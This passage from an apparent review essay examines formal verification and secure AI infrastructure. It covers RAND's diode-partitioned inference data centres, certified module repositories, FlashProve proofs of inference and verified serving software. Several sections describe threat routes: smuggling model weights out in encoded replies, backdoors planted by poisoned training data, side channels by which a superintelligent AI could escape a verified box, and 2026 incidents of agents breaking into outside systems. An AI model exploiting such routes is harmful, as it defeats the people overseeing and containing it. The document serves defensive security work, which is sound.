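False alarms would also be a serious problem with the millions of checks a day that Cankaya has in mind. If honest runs failed to match once in 100,000 checks, a million daily checks would produce ten false alarms. Cankaya notes that a mismatch does not show whether the cause was cheating, a hardware fault or a mistake in the checking software. The agreement will soon collapse if the two countries treat every mismatch as cheating, but if they routinely excuse mismatches, a cheater can use the same excuse. He proposes that they agree in advance on a procedure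 for investigating mismatches, but leaves its details open.

A match shows that the declared software gives the recorded output. The servers might still have used other software that gives the same output, or done extra work that nobody recorded. Cankaya's design tries to limit this with guards, inspections and an account of how much computing the servers could have done. The design is a working draft, and he asks engineers and security experts to look for mistakes in it.

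### Repositories of certified modules

Enyedi proposes a different remedy, in which programmers and AI agents build software only from modules that people have reviewed. Each module would come with a provenance record and an explicit description of how other software may use it. Certification would have several levels, and the most important modules could also have formal proofs. Programming tools would use this information to prevent unsuitable combinations.

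Such a repository could have stopped the torchtriton attack if the installer used no other source and each package name had only one owner. It could also have stopped the malicious LiteLLM releases if publishing a new version had required more than a stolen token. XZ Utils is a harder case because a trusted contributor hid the malicious code where reviewers would not expect it. A certificate might therefore have made people trust the backdoor more.

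Review also takes time, and projects such as Linux and PyTorch change constantly. Users may have to wait for urgent security fixes if reviewers certify only occasional versions, but rushed reviews provide less assurance. Enyedi acknowledges that certification at scale is unsolved, although Microsoft's reviewed modules for setting up cloud services show that reviewing a smaller, more uniform collection is feasible. His paper presents a design but doesn't test whether it would prevent attacks.

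Enyedi considers formal verification too expensive for most modules. That judgement may soon be outdated, now that AI agents have written most of the xv6 and Signal proofs. But a certified repository would still need experts to write and review the description of each module.

### Protecting the model as well as its software

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, extend the problem to the whole development of a model. They define integrity as freedom from secret or unauthorised changes that could affect the system's behaviour. They worry most about poisoned training data, which they consider more likely than other forms of tampering. They cite Anthropic research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to put a backdoor into models with up to 13 billion parameters.

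None of the defences in the table would detect those documents on its own. A verified and attested copy of PyTorch would train a model on them as it would on any other text. A signature on the finished weights would show who released them, but nobody can read weights the way a reviewer reads source code. The closest equivalent of a reproducible build would be retraining the model on the same data, which could take months for a large model and would require every step to be repeatable.

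Banerjee and Aarne therefore combine infrastructure security with records of where the training data came from, tests of the finished model and monitoring while people use it, though they admit that all four are underdeveloped. They want the US government to organise trial attacks on AI companies, write voluntary security standards, help companies share information about threats and fund research. The trial attacks seem the most useful first step, because they could show which defences fail in practice. Writing the standards would be harder, since nobody yet has a reliable test for a well-hidden backdoor in a model.

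Records of the training data could still help after an attack. If a developer had kept signed hashes of every file used in training, investigators could use them to check whether a suspicious document was among those files, but not whether it had changed the model's behaviour.

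## Proposals for AI data centres on verified software, and the objections

Banerjee and Aarne want to protect every stage of a model's development. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), a plan from the American research organisation RAND, covers only models that are already trained. It describes purpose-built sites where a model could answer requests without even the most advanced state attackers being able to steal or alter it. The plan divides each site into partitions, uses one-way links and calls for formal verification of the protocols that pass data between partitions.

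The sites should meet Security Level 5, the highest of five levels in RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* defines this level as protection that could plausibly stop a top-priority operation by the world's most cyber-capable institutions. Such attackers have state-level infrastructure and may have expertise years ahead of anything public. They would mainly want the model's weights, because anyone who copies them can use the model almost without restriction.

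### One-way links and the way out

A data diode lets data travel in only one direction. It can be as simple as an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and a receiver at the other. Even if an intruder controls the computers at both ends, no software can make the receiver send light back. The diode also blocks the acknowledgements that ordinary network protocols wait for, so the sender has to work without them, for example by sending every message several times.

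A site that answers requests has to let data both in and out. In a simplified layout, computer A receives prompts and passes them through a diode to computer B, which runs the model. B sends its replies through a second diode to computer C, which releases them to users. An intruder who takes over A can send B malicious prompts but cannot read anything from B. C needs the most protection because anything stolen from B has to pass through it.

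A small program on C could check each message before releasing it. A suitable theorem might be:

whatever bytes B sends, C releases at most one reply per request, and each reply contains at most 1,000 tokens from the model's vocabulary.

The theorem allows B to send anything, so the proof would not need to describe the model, PyTorch or the GPU. The GPU's direct access to memory undermines the seL4 proofs on an ordinary server, but it would not matter here because the GPU is in a different computer.

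An intruder in B could still hide the weights in the replies. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token can carry up to about 16.6 bits, so a 1,000-token reply can carry about 2 kilobytes. Stealing a model with 405 billion parameters, stored in one byte each, would take about 195 million replies, and many more if the replies had to look like normal text. The theorem would make theft through this channel slow, provided the operator also limits the number of requests.

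RAND calls its method "concept-to-circuit" because it starts from the purpose of the site and works down to the hardware. Designers include only the features that purpose requires, which leaves less to verify. They use formal methods for the components that need high assurance.

RAND says operators could build such sites today with proven technologies, but it also recommends starting with detailed designs and prototypes. The first claim is plausible for diodes and for small programs like the one on C, but it would not be for a site whose security depended on a verified GPU driver or learning library, since neither exists for the hardware and models the site would use.

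### What the operator gives up

Steve Comer of RAND and the consultant William Young described similar trade-offs a few months earlier. Comer and Young (2026), in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, start from the losses that the operator must avoid, list the steps the data centre has to perform, and remove every step and feature it can do without. They see limited benefit in the usual alternative of taking a general-purpose data centre and adding security controls. Their decisions would have large practical effects:

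| Decision in the slides | Likely effect on the operator |
|---|---|
| Delay-tolerant, intermittent availability | Users may have to wait, and some requests cannot be urgent |
| Fixed software and no networking | No routine updates or remote repairs |
| Custom, special-purpose design | The site cannot easily switch to other work |
| Restricted physical inputs | Replacing parts and adding equipment takes longer |
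| Minimal staff on site | Faults may last longer before someone can fix them |

The later RAND plan allows limited connectivity but keeps the fixed software and restricted access. RAND acknowledges that these constraints make the design unsuitable for general use, and recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Intermittent availability is a poor fit for emergency response, so a site built for that purpose would have to change at least one of these trade-offs.

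The design is also only for running models. Researchers who train a new model change their code constantly, so *SL5 Standard for AI Security* says that frontier development needs security standards that allow updates and keep researchers productive. A company could keep a finished model in a site like RAND's and still have its weights stolen from the less restricted site where it was trained.

### Proposals for proofs at every level

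Other researchers want proof to cover much more than the boundary of a data centre. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Steve Omohundro and Max Tegmark, a co-author of the 2015 research priorities, argued that powerful AI systems should provably meet human requirements. Their plan relies on software that comes with a proof of its properties and hardware that provably meets its specification. They expected AI to make the proofs practical to produce.

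*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes using three components to guarantee that an AI system is safe. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification in that world model. Suppose the system controls a pump, and the verifier proves that the pressure never exceeds 5 bar. If a faulty GPU kernel changes the sign of one of the controller's outputs, the pressure can exceed 5 bar even though the proof is valid. The guarantee therefore depends on the software and hardware that run the controller working correctly.

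In an online comment, Omohundro gives another reason to start with the hardware, which is that provable protections there would let people set hard limits on how much computing power an AI system can use and on its ability to copy itself. Such limits would apply whatever the system had learned, so nobody would need to understand its weights to enforce them. However, they would require new hardware and would not restrain a copy running on older chips.

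International research agendas give proof a smaller role. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann et al., 2026) had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, and Russell and Tegmark are both on its steering committee. It distinguishes between defining a system's purpose, building the system and verifying that it works as specified, much as Russell and colleagues did in 2015. But it uses "verification" broadly, and the priorities it lists under that heading include adversarial testing of several agents working together, which can find failures but cannot prove that there are none.

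### Projects that are building parts of the foundation

RAND has also looked at the software itself. Its study *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* examines whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure AI runs on, according to a 2026 page of the same title on the discussion site Society Speaks.

RAND is funding a practical test of this idea. Galois' *High Voltage* describes how two companies, Galois and Math, Inc., will try to verify part of WireGuard, the Linux software that many private networks use to encrypt their connections. They will work on the roughly 1,200 lines that perform the handshake, in which two machines agree on keys. One team will use Rocq and the other Lean, both with help from AI, and they want to prove that the deployed code follows the protocol and is memory safe. Galois hopes to reduce the work from person-years to person-days.

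Galois calls the project "win-win" because even a failed attempt would show what the tools still cannot do. That is reasonable for research, but knowing those limits would not help anyone who needs a secure data centre now. The handshake accounts for about one in every 26,000 lines of code in the Linux source tree.

The Keystone project targets software closer to the model, the inference-serving software that receives many users' prompts and schedules them on shared GPUs. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) explains that researchers at Imperial College London and the Swiss university EPFL are using AI to build this software with machine-checked proofs. The British research agency ARIA is funding the work on the principle that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI", since a proof checker would reject an invalid proof.

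Keystone's main concerns are attacks that stop the service and failures to keep users apart. A simplified example shows how users can get mixed up. Serving software keeps intermediate results for each conversation in numbered blocks of GPU memory. Suppose Alice's conversation uses blocks 3 and 7 and Bob's uses block 2. If the software pauses Alice's conversation and wrongly marks block 7 as free, it may give that block to Bob. When Alice's conversation resumes, both will use block 7, and her next reply may draw on Bob's text. A proof could rule this out by showing that, for any two conversations i and j that are not meant to share data,

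blocks(i) and blocks(j) have no block in common.

To rule out attacks that stop the service, the researchers also have to prove that requests eventually finish.

### Checking the reply instead of the software

A user could avoid trusting most of the server's software by checking each reply. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a prototype that produces a cryptographic proof that a particular model generated a particular reply. The operator first computes a commitment that fixes the model's weights, which takes about 39 minutes. Users download the commitment, a 6.5-megabyte file, once and check the proof that comes with each reply against it. An operator that has switched to a cheaper model should be unable to produce a valid proof.

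As with translation validation, a bug in the program that generates the proofs might make a correct reply fail the check, but should not make a false one pass. Users rely on the verifier rather than on that program. Anthropic and its partners wrote one verifier in Lean and proved that it accepts only statements covered by their theorem. They also wrote a faster one in C++ for everyday use, which gave the same results as the Lean one on every test proof.

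Anthropic warns that the published paper, the Lean version of the protocol and the running code might not match exactly. For instance, the C++ verifier could accept a false proof that was not in any of the tests. Users who need the stronger guarantee can run the Lean version, but somebody still has to read its theorems to check that they state the right thing.

The proofs currently require a lot of computation and storage. A proof for a 1,024-token request is nearly 19 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to check on 24 processor threads. Generating replies with proofs took about 72 times as much work per GPU as generating them with ordinary serving software. An outside evaluator might accept this overhead for a few tests that have to use the right model. But if only evaluators asked for proofs, the operator could give everyone else a different model.

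FlashProve could complement a secure data centre by letting outside users confirm which model answered. It does not protect the model's weights from theft, since a server can return a valid proof while an intruder copies them.

### Specifications that leave out what matters

A proof protects only against violations of its specification. In a New York Times article on companies that want to verify software with AI, Metz points out that someone must first define how an application should behave, and that designers cannot anticipate everything that will go wrong once people use it.

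Even the requirement that nobody may steal the model is hard to specify for a secure data centre. In the seL4 confidentiality theorem, confidentiality means that outsiders see the same thing whatever the secret is. A model's weights cannot be secret in this sense, because its replies depend on them. A rule that no part of the weight file may leave the site would be too weak, since a thief could encrypt the file so that the outgoing bytes no longer matched it. A limit on the size and number of replies is easier to state and prove, but it still allows the weights to leak slowly and a customer to train an imitation of the model on its replies.

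AI could make this problem worse. June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who run Proofcraft, which maintains the seL4 proofs, warn in Inc. Russia that developers may get a false sense of security if AI writes the specifications as well. Readers may find it hard to notice what is missing from a long, technically correct list of requirements.

*Accountable partial understanding* (2026) views these limits more positively, arguing that a proof's assumptions and boundaries give the proof its meaning because readers can inspect them. Nobody can say as precisely what a large set of passed tests leaves out. The paper also insists that people be able to check AI-generated evidence independently.

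This is a good answer when the property is simple, such as never writing outside a block of memory. It is less convincing when the real goal has no precise definition. Readers can inspect every assumption behind the limit on replies and still disagree about how much leakage is acceptable. But the operator would at least have to choose a number for the limit, which an ordinary security policy might leave vague.

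### Hardware and people outside the proof

Will Wilson, the head of Antithesis, objects that a proof cannot protect a system from hardware failures or its users' mistakes. Inc. Russia reports that his company spent millions of dollars on formal verification, and its tests then found more faults in the verified code. Antithesis sells software testing, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but other researchers have also found bugs at the edges of verified code.

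Attackers can sometimes cause the hardware failure themselves. Reading one row of a memory chip very rapidly can flip bits in a neighbouring row, an effect known as Rowhammer. A program proven to write only to its own memory could still change another program's data this way, because the proof assumes that memory keeps whatever programs store in it.

Omohundro would extend the proofs to the hardware. An engineer could model how often a memory chip refreshes each row and prove that no program can read a row quickly enough to disturb the neighbouring rows. That would deal with Rowhammer, but the new proof would assume that the factory made the chip as designed, so someone who altered the chip during manufacture could defeat it. Each further layer of proof makes an attack harder, but an assumption about the physical world always remains.

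Proof is still possible when hardware is unpredictable. If a GPU may add numbers in any order, a proof can cover every result it might produce by calculating a range that contains them all. However, these ranges can become too wide to be useful. For example, x − x is always 0, but if x lies between 0 and 1, a simple method that uses only the range of x calculates the extremes as 0 − 1 and 1 − 0, and gives a range from −1 to 1. Better methods track that both terms are the same x, but need more computation. The rounding bound for lean4-mlir was likewise too loose to be much use.

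Side channels, such as timing or power use, can leak information from a computer even if its software is perfect. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* concedes that a superintelligent AI could probably use them to escape from a formally verified "box". The essay still argues that boxes could be useful, depending on how AI capabilities develop, because a box that cannot hold every conceivable system might still hold the first dangerous ones.

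Human behaviour is harder to cover in a proof than the behaviour of chips. A verified program can require two employees to approve any release of the weights, but it cannot detect whether both have taken a bribe. Comer and Young address this by keeping as few people on site as possible. That gives an attacker fewer people to recruit there, but it also leaves fewer colleagues to notice something wrong.

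### Software that changes faster than its proofs

AI companies often change their serving software to support new models or reduce costs, and each change can invalidate a proof. Verification can also slow the changes down. Apple verified a cryptographic library, according to Inc. Russia, but has to update it cautiously because the audits take so long. Learning libraries change much more often than cryptographic algorithms.

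One response is to make the proofs cheaper. Inc. Russia reports that an AI tool completed a verification project on Signal's protocol in half a day for less than $500, after three specialists had spent five months on a similar task. If repairs became that quick, a company could repair its proofs with each update, much as it runs tests now. But a repair is routine only when the specification stays the same. If an update adds a feature, someone has to decide what the feature should do before an AI tool can prove anything about it.

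RAND proposes to stop changing the software, so that it needs only one round of proofs. But any bugs the proofs don't cover would also remain. If researchers discovered a serious flaw in the GPU driver a year after the site opened, the operator would have to either leave it and rely on the partitions to contain an attack, or repeat much of the original review with a new driver.

A better compromise may be to prove only the parts that rarely need to change. The checking program on computer C would still work if the operator installed a new model with the same vocabulary, and a larger vocabulary would change only one number in the program's specification. But if the model began to produce images, the limit on tokens would no longer make sense, and the program would need a new specification and proof.

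Engineers can also write software in a way that makes it easier to verify. In reply to Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro stresses designing systems so that their safety can be proved. The halting problem, which critics often raise, does not rule this out. It is a theorem that no method can decide for every possible program whether it will finish, but engineers do not need a method for every program. They can avoid loops without a fixed limit, as the Hyperkernel team did, so that an automatic solver can handle the code. This works best for new software. Rewriting PyTorch this way without breaking the programs that depend on it would be much harder.

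### How much a small verified part can protect

Even a perfect component may protect very little. If an attacker can reach the weights through ten independent weaknesses, a proof that removes one leaves nine. For example, a verified WireGuard handshake would not protect a company's weights if employees stored a copy on an ordinary laptop.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026) accepts that formal verification cannot eliminate every risk, but argues that it can secure large parts of the vulnerable components. Proving even just the properties that people can define formally would leave an AI agent fewer ways to exploit the system. It also predicts that AI coding agents will make verification practical for components that were previously too expensive to verify.

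A few thousand lines of verified code can protect a much larger system if every route an attacker could take passes through them, as every reply passes through computer C. If there are other routes, an attacker will probably choose one of those. RAND's partitions and diodes are therefore essential to the value of the proofs, because they remove the other routes. They must remove all of them, since even a forgotten maintenance cable would let an attacker bypass the verified program.

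In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to write verified software but says that this is no substitute for work on AI safety. He also doubts that explicitly written programs can compete with machine learning at what machine learning does best, so he expects a plan to replace general AI with verified programs to fail commercially.

This is a strong objection to relying on verified programs alone, but it does not apply to RAND's data centre, which would run an ordinary neural network inside the protected site. The network could still give harmful advice, and the checking program on C would release any advice that was short enough. The case for verified infrastructure is that it limits what else can go wrong. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* takes this argument furthest, suggesting that the threat of a superintelligent AI could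 justify hardening systems such as the power grid well beyond what would otherwise be worth the cost. An escaped model would then have fewer ways to gain power.

### When an agent reaches outside systems

When AI agents broke into outside systems in 2026, their developers attributed at least some of the incidents to misconfigured test environments. A proof might have ruled out a defect in the software that isolates an agent, but it would not necessarily cover a mistake in configuring that software.

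Casper and Mindermann's report says that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods will not be enough unless developers have stronger incentives to use them. The first of its ten principles for managing agents is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task requires. seL4 can enforce such a limit, but it will not block network access that someone has given the agent by mistake.

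Proofs can cover configuration too, if someone states what the configuration should achieve. Suppose the rules for a test environment allow connections to the test network, and an engineer adds a rule that allows any address on port 443 so that agents can download packages. An SMT solver can search for a connection that

the rules allow, and that ends outside the test network.

The solver would immediately find a connection, such as one to a public website on port 443. If the engineer deletes the extra rule, the solver can prove that no such connection remains.

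The result would still be misleading if one machine on the test network forwarded traffic to the internet. An agent's connections to that machine would end inside the test network, as the specification requires, but the machine would then pass the agent's requests outside. To prevent this, the specification has to cover the data's path to its final destination, including the settings of every machine that can forward it.
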